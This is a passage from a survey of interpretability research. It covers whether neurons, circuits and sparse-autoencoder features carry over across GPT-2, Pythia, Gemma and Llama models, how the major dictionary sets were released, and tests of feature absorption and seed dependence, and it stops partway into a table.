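A comparison of individual neurons, which are much smaller units than heads, gave a less encouraging result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across models that differed only in their random seed. They used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that other researchers had trained from scratch, and also tested Pythia-160M. They chose such similar models as the most favourable case because they expected that any larger change would probably make the neurons less similar.

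The team recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation will turn up by chance in a search through tens of thousands of neurons, so they also looked for the best match among random mixtures of neurons. A neuron's score is its average advantage over that baseline:

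$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's correlations average 0.8 with its best matches and 0.2 with the mixtures, the neuron scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they don't claim a principled basis for this cutoff.

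In total, 1.23% of neurons counted as universal in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. GPT-2 small, the field's standard subject, was the outlier at 4.16%. The paper suggests that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 small.

The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic such as medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that switching off universal neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions, and that over 80% of these neurons remained universal from one stage of training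 to the next.

Models with only 1 to 5% of their neurons in common could still be similar in other ways. If models store features as overlapping directions, two models could represent the same feature without having a matching neuron. Gurnee and colleagues treat the result as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviour, and propose repeating the comparison with dictionaries.

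They also found a pattern that does not depend on matching neurons one by one. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become more common from about the middle layer on. Near the final layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumber them. Five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

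### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

By 2024, researchers had found steps that persisted across models while the attention heads performing them changed, and layer-wide patterns that persisted although most neurons did not match. Whether two models have "the same" mechanism therefore depends on whether one compares steps, heads, layer-wide patterns or neurons. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates five kinds of correspondence, borrowing the idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells across brains by their function, connections and development.

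| Axis | Two mechanisms correspond if they... | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Found in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Similar timing across models |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | connect to other parts in a similar way | Work with previous-token heads |
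| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights | None known to Trott |

Some claims about a model cannot carry over to a retrained copy. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that identifies heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M as "noun phrase heads". The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers in a retrained copy, though the layer and the function might carry over. For Trott, only a shared function is strictly necessary for calling two mechanisms the same, while other similarities, such as being in the same layer, strengthen the case.

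Trott tried the framework on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. They are about the simplest heads a transformer can have, so they offered a good chance of finding something general. The experiment covered nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and 16 checkpoints per model. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the preceding token in a set of English stories. The whole analysis ran on a laptop, which gives some idea of how little computing power this research needs once someone else has trained the models.

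Strong 1-back attention emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Training step alone explained 95% of the variation in each model's strongest 1-back score. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes averaged 0.95. These correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also found that 1-back attention emerged slightly earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak in larger models.

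The location of these heads was less predictable than their timing. In Pythia-14M the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the four sizes had little in common beyond some sign of a peak in the middle layers. A researcher who found such a head in one training run would therefore have a good idea of when a similar head forms in another, but would still have to search for it.

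The experiment measured where heads attend but never switched any off, so it cannot show that these heads have the same effect on the models' predictions. It therefore did not test the functional axis, which Trott considers essential.

### Different circuits with the same function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested function directly, though within single models instead of between them. They asked whether a model uses different circuits to copy common and rare words. The model sees five random words followed by a target, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the Pile, plus a control set with a natural mix. They could do this only because Pythia's training data are public.

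They ran ACDC, the automatic search that deletes connections with little effect, three times under each of the five conditions in five Pythia models. The resulting 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. Judged by their connections alone, the circuits seemed increasingly specialised in larger models:

| Model | Connections found under all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy those connections recover alone | Benefit carried over to other conditions |
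|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 14% | 97% |

The first column of figures gives the shared core, the connections that a single model's circuits have in common across the five conditions. Pooling all three runs gives a stricter measure, which falls from 65.5% to 15.4%.

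The results in the last column suggest the opposite. Makou and colleagues added the connections specific to one condition to the core and measured how much accuracy improved under that condition and under the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gain was 75.6 percentage points under the connections' own condition and 73.3 under the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. For example, connections supposedly specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by only 1 point.

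Such a mismatch can arise whenever a model has redundant routes. Suppose head A passes a word to the output through head B or head C, and either is enough. On one set of prompts, removing B changes the predictions by slightly less than ACDC's threshold, so the algorithm deletes B and then has to keep C. On another set, removing B changes them by slightly more than the threshold, so the algorithm keeps B and can delete C. The two circuits, input–A–C–output and input–A–B–output, share only one of their five distinct connections, an overlap of 20%, although the model did the same thing both times.

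Repeated runs support this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs under the same condition. Yet a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test data as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models. A single run of ACDC thus finds one of many workable circuits, and differences between two such circuits are partly due to chance in the search.

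The researchers also tested whether their method could detect differences, using a case with a known answer. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of them, switching off attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off MLPs damaged only the recall. In those six models, the connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

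The copying circuits are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, the benefit again carried over almost fully, but the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

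The study also found that the usual way of scoring circuits can inflate their accuracy. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Scored this way, the shared core of Pythia-1.4B gained 85 percentage points of accuracy and looked almost complete.

Structural differences can still be meaningful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for separate circuits on variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of indirect-object variants, in all three models tested, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. Those pairs probably involve different mechanisms. But overlap would have been a poor way to identify them, because the median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and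 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

High overlap can mislead as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a set of multiple-choice questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Shared heads are therefore weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism. Within a model, running one circuit on the other's inputs is a better test. Researchers can't run the same test between models, because the heads of one have no fixed counterparts in the other, so they have to compare functions step by step, as Tigges and colleagues did.

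### Why the comparisons stop at small models

The main comparisons all use two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. In these studies, the largest Pythia model in which researchers traced a circuit has 2.8 billion parameters, and the comparisons between seeds stop at about 400 million. Pythia models of different sizes also share their architecture, training text and training procedure. Agreement between them shows that a result holds across sizes under this one setup, but Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it depends on the setup.

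The expense of training explains much of this. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power to train larger models repeatedly. They mention another group that trained ten copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B from different seeds but had not released the checkpoints. Trott adds that the models available for study were mostly built for particular research or commercial purposes, so they are not a representative sample of possible language models. OLMo 2, another open family, is one of the few alternatives Trott suggests.

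The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Tigges and colleagues picked behaviours that even small models can learn, which a comparison across sizes requires. They expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions, so models might differ more on them. The smallest models in the suite can't be used to test this, since Pythia-70M could not even learn indirect object identification.

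## The release of trained dictionaries, 2023–2024

Retraining a model changes most of its neurons, so in January 2024 Gurnee and colleagues proposed comparing models by their dictionary features instead. Researchers had few dictionaries to compare at the time. Heads and neurons come with a model, but researchers have to make a dictionary for each layer they study by recording millions or billions of activations and training a second network on them. Over the following year, an independent researcher, three AI companies and a university-led group trained large sets of dictionaries, only some of which outsiders could use.

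### Two starting points in 2023

Anthropic began with a model built for the experiment, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, used them to train dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

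The team had also tried to make dictionaries unnecessary by training models whose neurons could be interpreted directly. They forced neurons to be inactive most of the time, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A toy example shows why. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, is present at a time, and that each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right whenever A occurs and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features.

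A few weeks before Anthropic's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the residual streams of the public models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its authors came from EleutherAI, two other AI safety organisations and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

To judge thousands of features without reading them all, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from passages that activated it. The language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, dictionary features scored higher than the residual stream's dimensions and directions found by standard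 statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

The team also used the indirect-object task from earlier work on GPT-2 small. They ran Pythia-410M on two sentences with different names and copied feature activations from one run into the other, using ACDC to rank the features. They needed to copy fewer dictionary features than principal components, a standard way of breaking down data, to bring the model's predictions equally close to the target. Removing a single feature that responds to apostrophes made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's".

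*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of the Cunningham team, credits an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a co-author as the starting point for both projects, though the post's author did not know how directly that report had influenced Anthropic. The post treats the two results as a form of replication, which is encouraging because the groups worked on different models and different parts of the transformer.

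The two papers gave outsiders different materials to work with. Cunningham and colleagues published their code, and anyone could download the Pythia models. Anthropic published web pages showing the features of 90 dictionaries, with text that activated each feature and the tokens it made more likely. Readers could check the descriptions, but they had to use another model to intervene on features. Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, used another model and posted his code and trained dictionaries. He found that a large group of features that almost never activated had nearly identical encoder directions. Anthropic researchers later cited this result on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in a note on features that stop activating during training.

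### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) released 12 dictionaries, one per layer, each with about 25,000 features. Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, though it was not a very capable model. He did the work at MATS, funded by small grants and mentored by Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who both worked on Google's much larger release later that year.

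The dictionaries were cheap to train. Bloom had been spending about 20 hours and $10 to train one with 50,000 features on a billion tokens. Training a smaller dictionary on only 300 million tokens cut the time to about 3 hours. At the same hourly price, training all 12 would cost less than $20, not counting failed attempts.

Bloom published the weights, the training code and pages showing what many of the features respond to. Access to the code made it possible for a reader to find, by the next day, a mistake in the implementation of "ghost gradients", a technique meant to revive features that have stopped activating. After further tests, Bloom reported that the technique had not worked as intended but the dictionaries were still quite good.

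### What OpenAI and Anthropic released

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the method worked on models that people were using. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

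Some features were far more abstract than an apostrophe detector. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images, and another to insecure computer code. When the researchers raised the insecure-code feature to five times its highest recorded activation, the model wrote a program with a serious memory bug. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably missing most of the model's features. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model.

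Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the training method in more depth in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Their autoencoder design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest features on each token. They also found ways to reduce the number of unused features. Up to 90% of features went unused in some tests without these measures, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, which was trained with them.

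Neither company let outsiders repeat these experiments:

| Dictionaries | Model weights | Dictionary weights | Web pages showing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | Public | Public | Public |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | Withheld | Withheld | Public |

With *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI released a paper, code, a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for features of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. It had already released some GPT-2 small dictionaries in December 2023. Anthropic also provided browsable pages for its features but left out details such as the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some graphs. Templeton and colleagues explain that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons".

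Publishing the GPT-4 dictionary without the model would have helped outside researchers little. To find which features are active in a new sentence, a researcher has to feed the model's activations for that sentence into the encoder, and only OpenAI could compute those activations. Outsiders could have compared feature directions with one another, but they could not have tested what any feature did.

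Outside researchers had to take OpenAI's results on GPT-4 largely on trust and do their own experiments on GPT-2 small, a model five years old. They could repeat the method with OpenAI's code, but experiments on GPT-2 small could not show how well the method would scale. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features was fixed.

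### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind produced the first large set of dictionaries for a more recent family of open-weight models, Gemma 2, and announced it in a blog post, *Gemma Scope*, on July 31, 2024. In the paper of the same name, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain that they trained so many because researchers need dictionaries at every layer to trace a circuit through features. Earlier dictionaries for modern models usually covered the residual stream at one layer, and the largest were for closed models.

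Gemma Scope covers three sites in each layer of the two smaller models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. In the table below, K stands for 1,024 features and layer numbers start at zero.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Sizes available at every layer and site | Further sizes, for the residual stream only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 26 | 16K, 64K | 32K, 128K, 256K and 512K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
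| 9B, base | 42 | 16K, 128K | 32K, 64K, 256K and 512K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B, base | 46 | None | 128K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B, chat | 42 | None | 16K and 128K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to answer users. Google trained the 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the 1M dictionaries on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. In total, there are more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. Google also released each dictionary at several levels of sparsity, for more than 2,000 downloadable dictionaries in all. Anyone may reuse the dictionaries under a permissive licence, but the Gemma 2 models have a separate Google licence.

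The dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had brought to sparse autoencoders earlier that July. Let $a = W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}$ be the list of numbers that the encoder computes from an activation $h$. A standard SAE sets the negative entries of $a$ to zero. JumpReLU also sets small positive entries to zero:

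$$z = a \odot H(a - \theta)$$

$\theta$ holds a positive threshold for each feature, learned during training. The step function $H$ is 1 where its input is positive and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If every threshold is 0.5 and $a$ is (2, 0.3, −1), ReLU returns (2, 0.3, 0) but JumpReLU returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU removes the weak 0.3, which could be interference from an overlapping feature, and keeps the strong activation at its full value.

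Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. This replaces the standard penalty on the sum of their strengths, and with it the incentive to understate them. In the earlier example of French text with a strength of 2 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the correct value of 2 now costs 0.1 and 1.95 costs 0.1025.

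The count of active features has no useful slope, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator. The dictionary keeps its sharp jump when it processes an activation, but the training program uses an artificial slope to compute gradients for values very close to the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues had to choose the width of this band of values carefully, because a band that is too wide makes the gradients inaccurate, and one that is too narrow prevents the thresholds from training and the dictionary from becoming sparse.

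Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations better than other recent designs at the same average sparsity.

Gemma Scope also includes one set of transcoders, for the 2B model, and their results were an early reason for caution about relying on GPT-2 small. Dunefsky and colleagues had found that, at the same sparsity, transcoders preserved GPT-2 small's predictions better than SAEs on the MLP output did. Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B. They could not tell whether this was due to the model's newer MLP design, the training method or a bug in one of the two projects.

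### What a full set costs

The residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The encoder of a 16K dictionary needs one weight for each pair of dimension and feature, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75.5 \text{ million weights}$$

Covering three sites in each of 26 layers takes 78 dictionaries, with about 5.9 billion weights in total. This figure is approximate because the attention dictionaries read a vector of a slightly different length. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, so even the smallest complete set of dictionaries is more than twice its size. The 64K set is four times as large as the smallest set, at about 24 billion weights.

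A single dictionary is much more manageable. By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running it takes about two. Training one 16K dictionary on 4 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Running Gemma 2 2B on the same text to get the activations would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁹, more than ten times as many.

It is therefore worth running the model once and saving the activations, if there is enough disk space. At one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each token produces a vector of 3,584 four-byte numbers, which comes to about 100 tebibytes (TiB) over 8 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (PiB) in all, roughly 200 times as much. They estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. The disks also had to be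 fast, because training even one dictionary on the 9B model used more than a gibibyte of data per second.

Training the larger dictionaries also took a lot of processor time. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to train a 128K dictionary on a batch of 4,096 tokens, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. Training one such dictionary for each site and layer of the 9B model would take those eight chips about four months, and Google trained dictionaries at several levels of sparsity. Altogether, Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

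A university group could afford to repeat Bloom's project or to train a few dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2, but few could have afforded to train the whole set. Lieberum and colleagues released it partly because the cost of training a comprehensive set was limiting what researchers outside industry could attempt.

### A university-led set for Llama

A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai nevertheless produced a similarly ambitious set three months later. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers, with 32K and 128K features at each. Three of the positions match those in Gemma Scope, and the dictionaries at the fourth are transcoders. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the set has about 172 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model.

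He and colleagues trained their dictionaries with TopK, which can turn off a feature simply because others on the same token are stronger. After training, they therefore replaced the limit on active features with a threshold, set to keep the average number of active features the same. The threshold works like JumpReLU and applies to each feature independently. They also began training with a limit of 4,096 active features per token, the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and lowered it over the first tenth of the run. Otherwise, some features did not activate until halfway through.

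Llama Scope also differs from Gemma Scope in its training text. Google used text from the same distribution as Gemma's own training data, which it has not published. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public collection, and released its training tools, so another group with enough hardware could repeat the work or change part of it. The project shows that outside researchers can train dictionaries for a company's model if the company has released the weights. Two Shanghai research institutes also took part, however, so an ordinary university department might still be unable to pay for such a project.

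### What a downloaded dictionary fixes for its user

People who use a released dictionary cannot change the decisions its trainer made. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists several of these decisions for Bloom's first GPT-2 dictionary, which reads the residual stream just before the first layer, has 24,576 features, and was trained on 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

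| Choice | Example | Possible effect on later research |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2, not Gemma 3 | A newer model needs new dictionaries |
| Base or chat version | Llama Scope covers the base model | Features from chat training may be missing |
| Layer and site | Three layers of Gemma 2 27B | Researchers cannot follow features through every layer |
| Number of features | 16K or 1M | Decides how finely the dictionary divides concepts |
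| Sparsity | 12 to 71 active features per token in Bloom's set | Changes how many features an explanation has to include |
| Training text | Mostly English for Gemma Scope | Other languages may be poorly covered |
| Passage length | 64 tokens for OpenAI, up to 1,024 for Llama Scope | Features that need a long context may be missing |

A report that Gemma has "a feature for place names" may reflect the number of features in the dictionary as much as the model itself. A small dictionary might have one feature for place names where a larger one has separate features for cities, rivers and countries, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues note that large dictionaries may also use their extra capacity for common combinations of existing features rather than new features. Google released the range of sizes at layers 12 and 20 partly so that others could study the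 effects of dictionary size.

Lieberum and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to rebuild activations from the chat version. The model's predictions were only slightly worse than with dictionaries trained on the chat version, but the gap was wider when the team measured how accurately the dictionaries rebuilt the activations. They guess that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token, though someone studying how a model refuses harmful requests might need those features.

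A dictionary's features can respond to kinds of input absent from its training data, though that data may still limit how well the dictionary works. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, with no conversations in the format Claude was trained on, yet some features responded to images and to that format. Gemma Scope's dictionaries did worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the training text was mostly English.

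Users of Gemma Scope can compare dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels, unlike users of a single dictionary. But they are limited to the dictionaries that were released, and the selection is widest for the middle layers of the two smaller models.

### How SAELens and Neuronpedia spread the dictionaries

Bloom also helped make other people's dictionaries easier to use. He and David Chanin maintain SAE Lens, a library that loads ready-made dictionaries, trains new ones and produces summaries of their features. It works alongside TransformerLens, so a researcher can load GPT-2 small with one command and a dictionary for it with another, and switch dictionaries by changing the name. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 dictionaries, Bloom converted them to the same format. Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* page, for an OpenAI dictionary with 131,072 features, lists his copy as the source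 of the files.

Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features without writing code. Johnny Lin and Bloom announced it in March 2024 as a platform for research on sparse autoencoders. Users can search for a concept, read the passages that activate a feature, see a suggested description, or strengthen the feature and watch the model's answer change. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges helped Google build an interactive demonstration for Gemma Scope on the site, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* directed readers to it.

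Neuronpedia gives each feature a fixed identifier. For example, "5-res-jb" refers to Joseph Bloom's dictionary for the layer 5 residual stream, and a number after it identifies the feature. Researchers can therefore discuss the same feature and check each other's descriptions of it. If each had trained a separate dictionary, the features would be in a different order and might not match at all. Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped that Llama Scope would likewise give researchers a "common language".

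Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists five sets of dictionaries from February to July 2024, by Bloom, OpenAI, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and others. The next additions date from November 2026. By then Google had released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a larger set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) and other academic work had begun to use it.

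## What tests of the released dictionaries found

A downloaded dictionary has thousands of features, many with plausible labels on Neuronpedia, but nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare them with. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they noted that researchers had not agreed on how to measure a dictionary's quality reliably. Researchers usually measured how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations and how few features it needs. A dictionary can do well on both measures and still divide the activations into pieces that the model does not use. Once large sets of dictionaries were public, several groups ran harder tests on them.

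### Features that miss cases they should cover

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma Scope on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn one direction in the model's activations from labelled examples.

In one dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that begin with S. It responds to most of them but not to "short". Another feature, 1085, responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Feature 1085 aligns with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as 6510 does, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Switching off 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching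 off any other feature. Once the "starts with S" component was removed from 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, and the general feature does not activate on those cases.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, where $s$ represents "starts with S" and $t$ represents "the word *short*". Other words starting with S produce the activation $s$, and "short" produces $s + t$.

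| Dictionary | Features active on "short" | Sum of their activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, $s$ and $t$ | 2 | 2 | Exact |
| $s$ and a merged feature, $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 | Exact |

In the second dictionary, the encoder vector for the general feature can be $s - t$, which gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty whether training counts the active features or adds up their strengths. Training therefore favours the dictionary whose "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder learned all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another.

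"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the paper on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to dominate. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about a word's first letter to another token position.

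A gap like this is a bigger problem for someone who wants a feature to catch every instance of deception than for someone exploring what a model represents. Newer designs may reduce it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. These contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general features to stay complete. *Tree SAE* (2026) develops another hierarchical design and still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption.

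### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much a dictionary depends on its random seed. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using different seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The features of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired features one to one across dictionaries to maximize the average similarity of their directions. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

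By this measure, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries with 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unmatched ones were also interpretable. For example, one responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that a model does not represent a concept just because a dictionary lacks a feature for it.

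The overlap also depends on the dictionary's design and training. It was higher for the standard ReLU design than for TopK, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found that smaller ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90% of their features. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with dictionary size. The comparison of designs did not include JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so similarities between two of them may partly reflect their common starting point.

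Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the same problem. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run, across several models and dictionary designs. Most of a dictionary's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions came from stable features. Unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space each time, even when none of them matched individually. Two pairs of arrows can similarly span the same flat sheet without having an arrow in common. On this view, the region is a property of the model, and only the choice of features within it depends on the dictionary.

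In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of a first one. The second dictionary split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend either looking for other ways to find basic units or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Partly random dictionaries score almost as well

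Even a reproducible feature could be an artefact of the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading designs each explained about 71% of the variation. But JumpReLU and two other designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Unlike these artificial features, real ones may not point in random directions or occur independently, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the experiment does show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

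The team then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder vectors. In a third, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
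|---|---|---|
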